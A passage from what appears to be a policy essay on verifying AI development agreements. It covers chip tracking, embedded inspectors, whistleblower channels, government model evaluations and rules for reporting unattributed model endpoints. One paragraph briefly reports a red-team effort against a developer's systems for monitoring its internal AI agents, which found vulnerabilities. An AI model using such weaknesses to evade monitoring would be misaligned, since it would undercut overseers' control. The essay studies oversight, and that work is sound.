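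The framework does not exist yet, so no company can breach it. If its transparency requirements came to include a register of models, observers could compare the register with public endpoints, as they compare two copies of a catalogue. An endpoint missing from the register would need an explanation. The Express Tribune doubts that international regulation will come about, given the rivalry between the United States and China.

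### Counting chips

Most work on verifying AI agreements starts with hardware. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and sorts the methods for finding hidden computing power into groups, which include satellites, power measurements, intelligence work and whistleblowers. None of the groups is for monitoring public endpoints. This omission makes sense for agreements meant to prevent training, since a model's endpoint appears only after training.

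New chips are relatively easy to track because a handful of companies make the essential parts. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. Existing chips are harder to track. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but it matched only 15% of the total to specific data centres.

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably find facilities that use more than 10 megawatts, roughly the power needed for 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and training uses 40% of that, 10,000 chips would take about 58 days to perform the 2 × 10²⁵ operations that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4. They would take about 290 days to reach 10²⁶, the threshold in California's law. A facility just below the satellite limit could therefore complete either training run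 within a year without being reliably detected.

A full count of chips would require monitoring equipment and inspectors at every large facility, and the cost rises as agreements cover smaller ones. Even then, the count would not show whether a company had respected a waiting period, because the same servers can answer a customer's question and help a researcher design the next model. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that enters and leaves a data centre, which would give inspectors raw evidence of what the chips did, but the method does not cover undeclared computers.

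### Inspectors and whistleblowers

Inspectors inside a company can ask who used a new model, when and for what, so they are much better placed than outside observers to enforce a waiting period. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes embedding evaluators with access similar to an employee's as the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down.

The first trials were small. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how one METR employee spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the break-in at Hugging Face. They could not query the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to often unreliable AI agents.

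Inspections take up staff time on both sides and expose trade secrets. The inspected company can also limit what the public learns. According to Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence from METR's November report on how far AI had accelerated the company's research. Inspectors also learn nothing about a laboratory that refuses to admit them or that nobody knows about. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) therefore separates its 28 mechanisms into those for finding covert projects and those for monitoring declared organisations.

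Whistleblowers can reveal both kinds of violation. A former OpenAI researcher, not an outside test, led Microsoft to admit in 2024 that Bing had run an early GPT-4 in a small trial. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates whistleblower programmes as highly feasible within a year, and suggests guaranteeing asylum and setting up reporting channels that can withstand intense state surveillance.

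Whistleblowing channels could be expensive. A government that wanted to hide a violation might block or alter messages and punish the sender, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that employees visit a building secured by the other side. Every employee would have to go, and stay for the same length of time, to hide who had something to report. At a company with 100,000 employees, one hour each per year would take up the working time of about 50 people. Whistleblowers may also misunderstand what they saw, and a small secret project may have nobody willing to report it.

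### Tests by governments

Government institutes have more expertise than most outside observers and can use secret test questions. The American institute CAISI published its evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026, between 7 and 37 days after DeepSeek released the model on 24 April. At that speed, a government would usually publish its results after a typical week-long preview had ended.

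CAISI and its British counterpart also jointly assessed the hacking abilities of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Joint assessments spread the cost and make a result harder to dismiss as one country's opinion. The Paris Call gave the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science a role in making such results comparable, and its signatories agreed to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format.

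Governments can test open weights on their own computers. For a foreign model available only through an endpoint, they must either get the developer's cooperation or risk revealing their secret questions to the developer. They may also distrust each other's results. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, therefore expects the United States and China each to carry out its own verification alongside the treaty's joint body.

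The draft also provides for challenge inspections, which one party can demand when it suspects another of a violation. Outside detection could be most useful here. A well-documented endpoint could justify an inspection of a company's records, even though it would not prove that the company broke the agreement. Public monitoring, unlike inspections, is cheap enough to run continuously.

### A procedure for reporting a find

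A report that might start an international dispute needs more care than a post about a new codename. An observer can follow six steps.

1. Preserve the evidence, as for any other find, and publish a hash of the files.
2. State the confidence separately for each claim. An observer may be certain that an endpoint exists, fairly sure which company made the model, and unable to say whether anyone broke a rule.
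3. Ask the developer and the platform whether the attribution is correct and when outsiders first had access. Two working days is a reasonable deadline for an ordinary case.
4. Have a second team repeat the test without knowing which developer the first team suspects.
5. Inform the authority responsible for the rule, or the national AI institute if no such authority exists, and mark everything that remains unconfirmed.
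6. Publish the result with the developer's reply, any disagreement between the teams, and later corrections.

The second team should collect answers from the endpoint before anyone contacts the developer, because the developer may respond by withdrawing it. The second team can analyse the answers while the first waits for a reply.

Repetition helps only if the two teams would make different mistakes. Suppose each team attributes a model wrongly 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong 0.25% of the time. If 3 of those 5 percentage points come from a shared mistake, such as relying on the same incomplete set of tokenizers, both will be wrong just over 3% of the time. The second team should therefore choose its own comparison models.

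Charnock and colleagues' recommendations for embedded assessments are a useful guide to the developer's part in the process. They would let the developer read a draft and redact sensitive information, but only on narrow grounds. The evaluators would keep editorial control and tell readers whether a redaction affects the conclusions. Serious concerns that the developer leaves unresolved would go to its board and, if necessary, to a government body. An outside observer has no contract with the developer and need not offer a right to redact, but should still withhold security flaws and personal data.

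### When to publish early

Early publication is justified when users are in danger, for example because an endpoint leaks their prompts or a chatbot encourages self-harm. It can also attract more testers before a short preview ends. A confidential inquiry might not have been able to send as many requests as Shrey's community investigation of Ox Alpha.

The main danger is accusing the wrong company, or even the wrong country. If a waiting period had been in force in March 2026, people who mistook Xiaomi's Hunter Alpha for DeepSeek V4 could have accused DeepSeek of violating it. Xiaomi claimed the model within a week, so a short delay before any accusation would have prevented the error. Union Alpha was riskier because users' guesses included both OpenAI, an American company, and Z.ai, a Chinese one. A government that acted on one of these guesses could have blamed a rival state for a product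 that neither company made. Even a correct attribution can mislead readers who assume that the company selling a product also trained the model. Cursor's Composer 2, for example, is built on a Chinese model.

An observer can often avoid the choice by announcing the endpoint at once and naming the developer later. If only the name is in doubt, an observer who is 80% sure of it should publish it early only if naming the right developer would do at least a quarter as much good as naming the wrong one would do harm. Wrongly claiming that a foreign company has broken an agreement could do very great harm, so governments should have a chance to check such a claim privately first. Amodei mentions American steps towards an incident hotline with China, which could be used for these checks.

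Early publication may also alert a developer that has something to hide, and the developer could then delete records or change the token counts that its endpoint reports. In such a case, the observer should tell the authority before publishing. But the observer should set the publication date in advance, since an authority may have its own reasons to keep an embarrassing finding quiet.

### Should developers have to give notice of tests?

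Governments could require developers to notify an authority before they test a model on the public under a codename or in a single country. The notice could be short and confidential, and list the developer's name, the model version, the countries, the dates and an emergency contact. This would go further than current domestic disclosure duties, which mostly depend on a model's size or on what counts as deployment.

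The case for notifying authorities is strongest for regional tests. An authority that had been notified of the Sydney test could have understood the complaint from India at once. People in a test market may also face greater risks than users elsewhere. allAfrica reports that a UN-backed scientific panel found that models can be less safe in many languages and recommended that countries test systems in their own languages.

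Notice would also make outside detection more powerful. An unfamiliar endpoint is usually legal at present. With a confidential register, an observer could report one and the authority could check whether anyone had declared it. The developer could still withhold its name from users, which would preserve whatever value anonymous feedback has.

Opponents of a duty to notify can point to the number of tests. Any regulator could handle OpenRouter's codenamed launches, but arenas run far more tests, many of them of minor variants that never become products. A register of future models would also be valuable to competitors and spies, and a government could start using the duty to forbid tests. Small developers would have to do the same paperwork as large ones.

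Developers might respond by moving tests to countries without the rule, or to private partners, where outsiders learn even less. A notice can also be wrong. Microsoft's spokesman was at first mistaken about the Indian tests, so a form the company completed in good faith might have omitted GPT-4.

These objections are strongest against a rule that covers every variant and requires approval. A narrower rule could require one notice per new model, exempt small changes and arena tests with few users, and let the test begin as soon as the developer files. Platforms already know who supplies each model, so they could submit the notice for small developers. Countries could discourage companies from moving their tests abroad by making notice a condition of selling in their markets. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, has suggested treating the principles of the Paris Call the same way.

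The rule would be easier to justify for regional tests than for week-long codenamed previews, because platforms advertise the previews and the models' makers usually identify themselves. An authority would not learn from either version of the rule how a company uses a model internally, so the rule would do almost nothing to enforce Amodei's waiting period.
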